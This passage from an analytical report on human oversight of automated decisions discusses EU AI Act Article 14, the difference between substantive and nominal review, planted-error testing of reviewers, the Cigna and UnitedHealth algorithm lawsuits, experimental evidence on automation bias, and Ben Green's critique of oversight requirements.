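This reading is sensible, since the claimant is no better off if four programs stop the payment instead of one. But it is not binding, and Article 6(3) refers to "an AI system" in the singular, so a provider could still argue in court that its module is a separate system. The reading is also harder to apply when an agency buys modules from four companies and connects them itself. The Commission is preparing further guidelines on how responsibilities are divided along such a supply chain.

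### Taking part in a decision and overseeing the system

Baum and Laux argue that approving every decision is different from overseeing the system, though many organisations will probably assume they are the same. An overseer watches the process from outside, whereas a person in the loop is part of it. By their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously, and in a position to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks it creates. Someone who only clicks "approve" 40 times an hour does not meet that definition, even if every decision requires their approval.

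According to one analysis, Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. The test in Article 22's wording is whether a person was part of the decision, which a token approval might satisfy, although regulators and courts interpret the article as requiring more than that.

Suppose that in the benefit case, the payroll feed attaches the wrong wages to 200 claimants in one month, and the agency has 25 caseworkers. Each would see about eight of these cases, scattered among thousands of others. A careful caseworker might reject several as oddities without learning that the feed is faulty. Someone who oversaw the agent by looking at all of the month's proposals together, rather than by approving individual suspensions, would see a sudden jump in undeclared wages from one data source and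 could stop the agent from using it.

The agency still needs someone to check each suspension carefully before it takes effect, as well as someone to monitor the agent. Baum and Laux note that periodic review corrects the system's future behavior but does not change a decision that has already taken effect. An audit on the 30th does little for a claimant who missed a rent payment on the 1st because of a suspension.

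The Act separates overseers from decision-makers less neatly than Baum and Laux do. It warns of automation bias particularly in systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, which suggests that lawmakers expected decision-makers to be among the overseers. The two-person rule for biometric identification is harder to reconcile with Baum and Laux's distinction. No one may act on a match until two people have confirmed it, so by their definition these people are taking part in the decision, yet the rule is in the article on human oversight. This does not refute their distinction, because they say they are not interpreting the Act's terms, but it means that an authority could accept a well-prepared approver as an overseer.

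One person can also hold both roles. Suppose the agency tells its caseworkers to report faults in the agent as well as approve its proposals. It helps that they know the files better than anyone. But a caseworker who reports that the agent has been wrong for a month also admits to approving its mistakes during that time. Caseworkers may also know the claimant only through the agent's summary, and Baum and Laux argue that an overseer needs to be able to judge at least partly independently of the system.

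They prefer to have someone else review the overall pattern of decisions or check compliance with the rules. Where the person who approves decisions is the only plausible overseer, they suggest designing the system to show where that person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. The invented agency could have a second official decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposals, then show caseworkers where their conclusions differed from the official's. The Act does not specifically require either arrangement.

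### What counts as effective

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not say how to measure it. It sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an agency cannot tell from the text whether a 90-second review is lawful. Any single number would be hard to defend across uses as different as policing and school admissions, and Baum and Laux point out that there is no agreed standard of "safe enough" to measure against.

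Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-1, is a draft that also covers logging and transparency.

The oversight standard is late, like most of the others. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only a standard on quality management had come out by then and that the rest were still in development. Even a finished oversight standard may not help the caseworker much, because the presumption of conformity covers the system, not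 the number of files the agency gives its staff.

In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has written a non-binding guide that applies Article 14's requirements to two fictional products. One is a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive.

AESIA recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses because an automated action may harm people's rights in ways that are hard to reverse. In its aid example, an official checks each family's economic and social information before approving the amount. The system should record its proposal and the official's decision so the authority can calculate how often they differ. The invented agency already does something close to this. By Baum and Laux's argument, this arrangement ensures that a person takes part in each decision, but not necessarily that anyone oversees the system.

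The guide's more useful idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot and correct the mistake. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training.

To run such a test, the invented agency could prepare 50 files in which the payroll feed names an employer the claimant has never worked for, and count how many suspensions its caseworkers reject. The Act does not require this figure, and AESIA does not suggest a pass mark. AESIA also confines the mode to test environments, because a planted error in a live system could cause a real error. Caseworkers will often know they are being tested, so they will probably read more carefully than usual. If they still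 approve 40 of the 50 suspensions, the agency will find it hard to call its oversight effective.

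## What separates substantive from nominal review

In a substantive review, a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome uses them. A nominal review is recorded but could not, or in practice does not, change the outcome. If an agency's caseworkers approve 40 out of 50 planted errors, for example, its review is mostly nominal. The legal tests of meaningful involvement are all meant to capture this difference, but most leave the details open.

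In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies relevant to accountability for AI language models. They found that this literature calls for human oversight without stating who reviews decisions, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule them. The EDPS says organisations should not use a human reviewer to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

"Information" has to include some evidence besides the system's own account. "Authority" is of little use if the reviewer can exercise it only after the decision has taken effect, or is punished for exercising it. Together with competence and time, that makes six conditions, and a review can fail if any one of them is missing.

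An ideal caseworker at the invented agency would have ten years' experience, 20 minutes for each file, and access to the original records. She could refuse or postpone any suspension without her manager minding, and she would see the file before the payment stopped. She would probably notice that the wages belong to someone else. Removing these advantages one at a time shows how each affects her review.

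### Evidence and competence

Suppose a reviewer cannot open the records and sees only the agent's summary, which mentions undeclared wages and a high fraud score. She reads it closely for 20 minutes, finds no contradiction and approves the suspension of benefits. The mistake is in the records, which the summary reports accurately, so she could not have found it by reading the summary more carefully.

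The original payroll entry would have helped her a little, because it names an employer the claimant never mentioned. The bank feed would have helped more, since it shows no wages from that employer. A mix-up in the payroll feed affects the fraud score but not the bank's records. The missing wages don't prove that the claimant is honest (there could be a second account), but they are a good reason to phone and ask.

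Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that AI systems show the exact passages they relied on, keep evidence separate from inference, and display conflicts between sources instead of silently resolving them. They use the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where a system's conclusion looks well supported because it cites documents, but those documents do not justify it.

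A new recruit with the same records, time and powers could still fail for lack of competence. He might see that no wages reached the account, assume that an official payroll record must be right, and conclude that the claimant is hiding the money elsewhere. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either experts in the field or people trained to detect AI failures. The reviewer in the benefit case needs some of both kinds of knowledge, because he has to know that payroll records can be wrong and that the fraud score repeats whatever the payroll record contains.

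A reviewer needs to be competent but does not have to be better than the system overall. A caseworker may be much worse than the agent at comparing a year of bank entries and still be the only one who can phone the claimant. Requiring competence is still awkward when the system is supposed to be better than people. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that the people whose imperfections a system is meant to overcome end up overseeing it, as often happens in AI-based medical diagnosis.

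### Time, and Cigna's batch denials

Even the ideal caseworker fails if she has 90 seconds instead of 20 minutes. If she needs 20 seconds to open each of the four data sources, she has ten seconds left to compare them.

Patients sued the US health insurer Cigna in July 2023 over PxDx, an algorithm that checks whether a treatment matches preset criteria. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarises their allegation that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to reject claims in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

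No court had tested these figures when the judge made this order. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

According to the complaint, Cigna promised in its insurance policies that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because, even by the patients' account, doctors used the algorithm. The judge rejected this reading, reasoning that a plan that requires a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The patients could therefore proceed with their claim that Cigna breached its duties to them. But their claims for the denied benefits failed because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

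The ruling interprets the policy and does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The clearest factual finding in the order favoured Cigna. PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after.

Only two named plaintiffs remain after another left the case by agreement in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month the parties proposed new deadlines: 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a wider group, and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

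A very short review can be substantive. A clerk can reject an exact duplicate of a bill in a second or two. But a doctor who spends a week working out criteria and then applies them to thousands of claims at once has reviewed only a rule, even if the criteria are good. Nobody has considered whether a particular patient is an exception to it.

### Authority, penalties and UnitedHealth's predictions

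Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand when to act and have enough control to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

The ideal caseworker would have too little authority if she could only add a comment to the file. She might work out that the wages belong to someone else and write this down, but her manager could then confirm the day's suspensions in bulk without reading the comments. She would also have too little authority if she could only approve or reject, because she will often suspect a mistake without being sure. She needs a third option to keep the payment going while she checks.

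A reviewer can have full authority and still be afraid to use it. If her annual appraisal counts every refusal as a mistake unless her manager later agrees with it, she will refuse only when she is certain. Extra work can also deter her, such as a ten-minute form for each refusal when an approval takes one click. Kasneci and Kasneci sensibly recommend that reviewers justify their decisions in their own words, but an agency that asks for reasons only when reviewers disagree with the system discourages disagreement.

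In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, the insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026) writes that staff targets are part of the dispute over nH Predict, an algorithm from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. He says the algorithm predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* cites a report by the health news site STAT that UnitedHealth managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to individual patients, staff had formal authority to depart from the prediction but a strong reason not to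 use it. UnitedHealth has said the tool is merely "a guide".

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to deny care although their insurance documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a judge dismissed several of their claims because federal law takes precedence but let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides what it covers, and the court has left that question for later in the case.

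The same order, from March 2026, requires UnitedHealth to hand over evidence that can matter in such a dispute: records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about care, and documents from its internal AI Review Board about nH Predict. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code.

The court also cited a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the patients' account but does not show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

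The patients suing UnitedHealth want compensation for overpaying for insurance, as well as for denied care. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the price included a claims review that customers did not get. Under this theory, a nominal review harms customers whatever it decides. On 1 September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved.

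No trial has taken place. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the court's September *Scheduling Order* (2026) told the parties to propose extensions.

### Reviews that come too late

Even an ideal caseworker may get a file too late to prevent harm. If it reaches her a week after the payment stopped, she can restore the payment, but the claimant may already have missed the rent. How much the delay matters depends on what the reviewer can still undo. A bank that wrongly lowers a customer's credit limit overnight and corrects it the next morning has done little harm.

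Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case against UnitedHealth, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. As Potter recounts the complaint, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. A successful appeal could have refunded the family's money, but it comes too late for patients who missed care because their families could not pay.

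Appeals are also rare. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth's denials were reversed in about 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 90% figure covers only appealed denials, so it isn't the overall error rate that some people have called it. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and the error rate among the other 99,800 denials can't be determined from these figures.

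### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers override a system, and a rate near zero is a reason to look more closely. But the rate does not measure how accurate the reviewers' decisions are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 40, a rate of 4%. Reviewer A is right in 30 of those overrides, while Reviewer B, who picks proposals at random, is right in about two.

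| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Correct proposals overridden | 0 | 10 | 38 |
| Wrong outcomes left | 50 | 30 | 86 |
| Share of errors caught | 0% | 60% | 4% |
| Share of correct proposals overridden | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Reviewers A and B both override 4% of decisions. But A reduces the number of wrong outcomes from 50 without review to 30 (20 missed errors and 10 new ones), while B increases it to 86 (48 missed and 38 new).

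The last two rows show the difference. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which also describes how well a radar operator can tell an aircraft from noise. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their response bias. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong proposals from right ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer calls a proposal wrong when in doubt.

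The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′, is z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct proposals overridden). The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For reviewer A, d′ is 0.25 − (−2.31), or about 2.6. For B, it is zero because B overrides correct and incorrect proposals equally often.

A reviewer can be as sensitive as A but more suspicious. If the curves are normal, such a reviewer could catch 90% of the errors while overriding about 10% of the correct proposals. This would leave five missed errors and add about 95 new ones, for a total of about 100 wrong outcomes, twice as many as with no review. The agency might still prefer this reviewer, because a wrongful suspension can make a claimant lose their home, while a wrongful override costs the agency some money until the next check. If a wrongful suspension is more than about six times as bad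 as a wrongful override, the suspicious reviewer does less harm than A.

The value of a review also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the agent improves until only 10 of its 1,000 proposals are wrong, and A's two rates stay the same. A now catches six errors and introduces about ten, leaving about 14 wrong outcomes instead of 10. If all errors are equally bad, A's review now does more harm than good.

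### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To calculate either rate, the agency has to know which proposals were wrong, and normally it does not. It could ask a second official to decide a sample of files from scratch. But if 5% of proposals are wrong, the official has to go through about 1,000 files to find 50 errors. Planting 50 errors, as in the "forced error" mode that Spain's AI supervisor recommends, takes much less work.

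Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of the 50, or 60%, the margin of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 50 errors each, the agency cannot reliably tell a caseworker who catches 60% from one who catches 70%. It would need about 370 planted errors to reduce the margin to five points.

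This margin accounts only for chance. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors, no matter how many are planted. The agency should therefore copy mistakes that have actually happened, such as a payroll record attached to the wrong person, who had a similar name and the same date of birth.

The test also has to include correct proposals, because otherwise a caseworker who rejects everything gets a perfect score. If half of the files contain errors, caseworkers will probably be more suspicious than they are at work, where 95% of the files are fine. A test with 50 errors and a realistic error rate needs 1,000 files, which takes 25 hours at 90 seconds each. An agency may reasonably use a test with a higher error rate, as long as it does not treat the result as the rate at which its staff catch errors in normal work.

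### Reviewers who are hard to classify

Some diligent reviewers always agree with the system because it is always right. Suppose a caseworker thoroughly checks 60 suspensions in a month, and all 60 are justified. Although she changed no outcomes, her review was substantive if she would have changed one that was wrong.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a similar test from the philosophy of human control over machines. A system "tracks" a reason if it would behave differently if that reason were different. By this test, the diligent caseworker tracks the evidence, and a colleague who clicks "approve" 60 times does not. They have the same override rate, but a few planted errors would probably tell them apart. A target for the override rate would push the diligent caseworker to reject justified suspensions, like reviewer B.

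A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can still catch some errors, such as a proposal to suspend a payment because the claimant moved house when the law does not allow this. But she cannot tell from the summary whether the agent used the wrong wage figures. Her review is therefore substantive for legal errors but nominal for data errors, and an agency that relies on her should know which kind its agent makes more often.

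If officials carefully check only a sample of suspensions before they take effect, say one in 20, the claimants in that sample get a substantive review. The agency should not record the other 95% of files as reviewed, because no official checked them.

The sample can still protect them indirectly. Of the 200 claimants with the wrong wages in the earlier example, about ten would be in the sample, and a small team that reads all the sampled files could well notice ten similar mistakes. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs.

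### The caseworker in the benefit case

The caseworker in the invented case meets some of the conditions. The agency's rules allow them to refuse a suspension, and they see the file before the payment stops. Nothing suggests that the agency punishes refusals as such. But a ten-minute phone call to a claimant takes the time needed for almost seven other files, which may well feel like a penalty to someone who has to clear 40 an hour.

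The caseworker does not have enough time, and this alone makes the review nominal for a mistake like this one. They may also lack the evidence, because the software may not let them open all four data sources, and the competence, because they may not know where the fraud score comes from.

The agency could fix part of this without giving every file 20 minutes. The software could show the reported wages next to the money that reached the account, and the agency could allow ten minutes whenever the two disagree. If they disagreed in one file out of ten, and the rest still took 90 seconds, a caseworker would clear about 25 files an hour instead of 40. With ten minutes, the caseworker would have had time to phone the claimant, who could have explained that the job was someone else's.

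## How well human reviewers catch errors, and whether to require them

With ten minutes and access to the bank records, the caseworker in the invented case could catch the mistaken wages, but might not. In most experiments, people who review an AI system's advice miss many of its errors, and some also reject good advice. A few groups have done better, notably child-welfare workers who had information about a family that the system lacked.

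### Two experiments on hiring

In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested whether such reviewers correct a biased system. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the US, who had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and pick three candidates to interview. Of the four similarly qualified candidates, two were white and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth CV was written for a different job, to check that participants were paying attention.

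Each participant first chose without advice. They then did the task three more times with recommendations from a simulated AI: one balanced set, one moderately biased set and one that favoured a single group completely. The researchers based the moderate bias on bias they had measured in real language models.

Without advice, participants picked mostly white candidates for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were about 45% less likely to pick mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates.

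These participants were not professional recruiters, and following the AI did not make them hire worse people, since the four main candidates were about equally good. They also saw each kind of bias only once. Choosing a white candidate over an equally qualified Black one does not look like a mistake in a single case, because the bias shows only across many cases. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that case-by-case review fails to stop discrimination than that reviewers would miss plain factual errors. However, the researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention.

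The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Members of the public had earlier played the applicants, adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money.

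About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the grade the AI gave for each characteristic, so participants could see men gaining points for their gender.

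The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the discriminatory AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

Automation bias does not fully explain this, because the professionals often overrode both systems. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Their own preferences, such as Germans' preference for German applicants, influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one. As a result, they let through much of the system's bias, added some of their own and gained no accuracy.

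Leaving gender and nationality out of the model did remove the gender bias, but it reduced the model's measured accuracy from about 91% to 85%. In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical studies come closer to the invented case because they often have a correct answer that a reviewer could find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some containing planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they missed false statements about as often as omissions.

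*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but experienced reviewers still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

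Wrong advice can thus leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes the same pattern in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct suggestions helped them greatly, but incorrect ones made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Inexperienced doctors often stand to gain or lose the most from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. If a hospital gives every doctor the same tool, its junior doctors may therefore improve on average but become worse at noticing when the tool is wrong.

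### Whether reviewers lose their skill

People who rely on a system for years may also forget how to do the work without it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the ironies of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI and claim that extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them.

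The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen, and the doctor decides whether each one is real. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

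A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was also not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed in the clinics.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a related but different measure.

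| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After they stopped using it, these doctors did about as well as they had before, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly during or after use of the software.

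The Norwegian study casts doubt on the size of the Polish effect but does not rule out a smaller one. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A true value of about 0.8 would fit both studies. Each Norwegian doctor also did only 69 to 312 procedures with the software, which may be too few for a doctor to lose a habit. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so their improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

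The sensible response to this uncertainty is for a benefit agency to have caseworkers decide a few claims from scratch each week. Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar measures, including rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, but do not report how well these work.

### Why some reviewers do catch errors

Much of the pessimism about human review comes from research on risk scores in criminal justice. Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Seeing a risk score made them more accurate, but they still did worse than the score alone. They could not tell when the score was wrong, and they responded to it differently for Black and white defendants.

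*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews this and later work and finds similar problems outside the laboratory. Judges in several US jurisdictions often override recommendations to release defendants, which increases detention. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Gaudeul and colleagues have since found that HR staff and bankers also depart from the advice often, but not where it is wrong.

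The child-welfare workers are the main exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and software gives them a risk score for each family. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow the software when the score it showed was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

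These screeners had heard from the person who reported the family and could look at the family's records. The participants in Green and Chen's experiment had little beyond the facts the score was based on. This may be the most important difference between the two studies, since a reviewer who has only the system's inputs can correct it only by weighing them better. But extra information evidently isn't enough, because judges have plenty of it.

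NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, compared lists of candidates made by recruiters, by an AI, and by both together. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the combined lists were the fairest. This conflicts with the discouraging results of the two hiring experiments, but these recruiters searched for candidates themselves, while the participants in the experiments chose from a fixed set.

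Artificial tasks may also make reviewers look worse than they are. As *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most experiments on oversight use such tasks and measure stand-ins for what matters in practice. A participant who earns a few euros has less reason to investigate a doubtful case than a screener who thinks a child is in danger. But participants also know they are being studied and do not have 40 files an hour to clear, which may make them perform better than reviewers do at work.

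### What makes reviewers better or worse

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. One remedy is to make them decide first, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. The designs did not eliminate that reliance, and people liked the most effective ones least.

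Whether a reviewer should see the AI's recommendation first depends on the task. In the NERDS study, gender fairness improved when recruiters looked at the recommended candidates first and then searched for more. Those recruiters could add to the AI's list, but a caseworker reviewing a suspension has to accept or reject the agent's proposal. The agency should therefore probably hide the proposal until the caseworker has looked at the records. This takes longer, and it doesn't help if the caseworker clicks through to the proposal without reading the records.

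Explanations have been disappointing, though policies often call for them. Green cites experiments in which they did not help people use an algorithm's predictions, and others in which they increased trust in wrong recommendations. In one experiment, explanations increased people's trust in the algorithm even though they had nothing to do with how it worked. The grades shown on screen in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were effectively an explanation too, and they did not make participants resist the discriminatory AI.

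Showing a caseworker the payroll entry itself lets them check the AI's claim, whereas an explanation such as "high risk because of undeclared wages" gives them a reason to agree with it. People also defer to an AI more when its output is difficult to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Workload has a similar effect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put volunteers in a flight simulation with an automated system that monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed its failures reliably when they had nothing else to do, but missed many when they also had to steer and manage the fuel.

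Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments suggest people mostly become quicker to answer "nothing there", rather than worse at seeing. If caseworkers behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of the agent's errors as it improves and those errors become rarer.

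Feedback could correct this drift, but reviewers rarely get any. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment tested neither remedy. A benefit agency will hear about some wrongful suspensions through appeals, and could at least send those files back to the caseworkers who approved them.

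Training has produced modest results. Green notes that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system. Evidence from medicine is somewhat more hopeful. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI support when they also learn how such systems work and fail.

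Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people connect a racial group with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it first were up to about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the effect may be much smaller or absent.

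### Green's argument against requiring oversight

Given this evidence, Ben Green argues that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make their algorithms safe. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgement about a particular output when the algorithm produces it, not regular audits or public control of the system. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments justify the use of risky algorithms by requiring a person to oversee the decisions.
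2. This protects the public only if overseers can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. In general, they cannot.
4. The requirement therefore leaves the harms in place while giving legislators, courts and the public a false sense of security.
5. It also shifts blame from the leaders and vendors who chose and designed the system to the staff who operate it.

For the first premise, Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. In a typical example of the second group, the documentation for a sentencing or bail algorithm states that the score may be wrong and that judges are free to ignore it.

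The second premise is true if the purpose of oversight is accuracy. Defenders of oversight who have other purposes in mind can reject it.

The third premise fits most of the experiments, but Green overstates it a little when he says that people cannot reliably perform *any* of the functions that policies assign to them, even though he mentions the Allegheny screeners himself. A fairer summary is that reviewers usually fail, and nobody should assume a particular group will succeed until it has been tested.

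The fourth premise is about politics, and experiments on reviewers cannot establish it. Green's best illustration is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in the program but let judges consider its scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate and fair. He thinks the court should have examined the program more closely instead of trusting judges to make up for its faults.

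It is harder to know whether the court would have banned the scores or allowed them anyway if it had not been able to point to the judge. Green's fourth premise depends on a ban being a reasonably common outcome in such cases. Still, an agency that can answer every criticism with "a caseworker decides" does seem to have less reason to fix its payroll feed.

### Making institutions prove that oversight works

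Green proposes to move the burden of proof to the institution in two stages. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone or to ban them altogether.

The agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in this kind of decision. It may not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy, violates basic rights or is poorly suited to the task, even with a human overseer. If it plans to rely on oversight, it needs evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It must then publish its justification, and can start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

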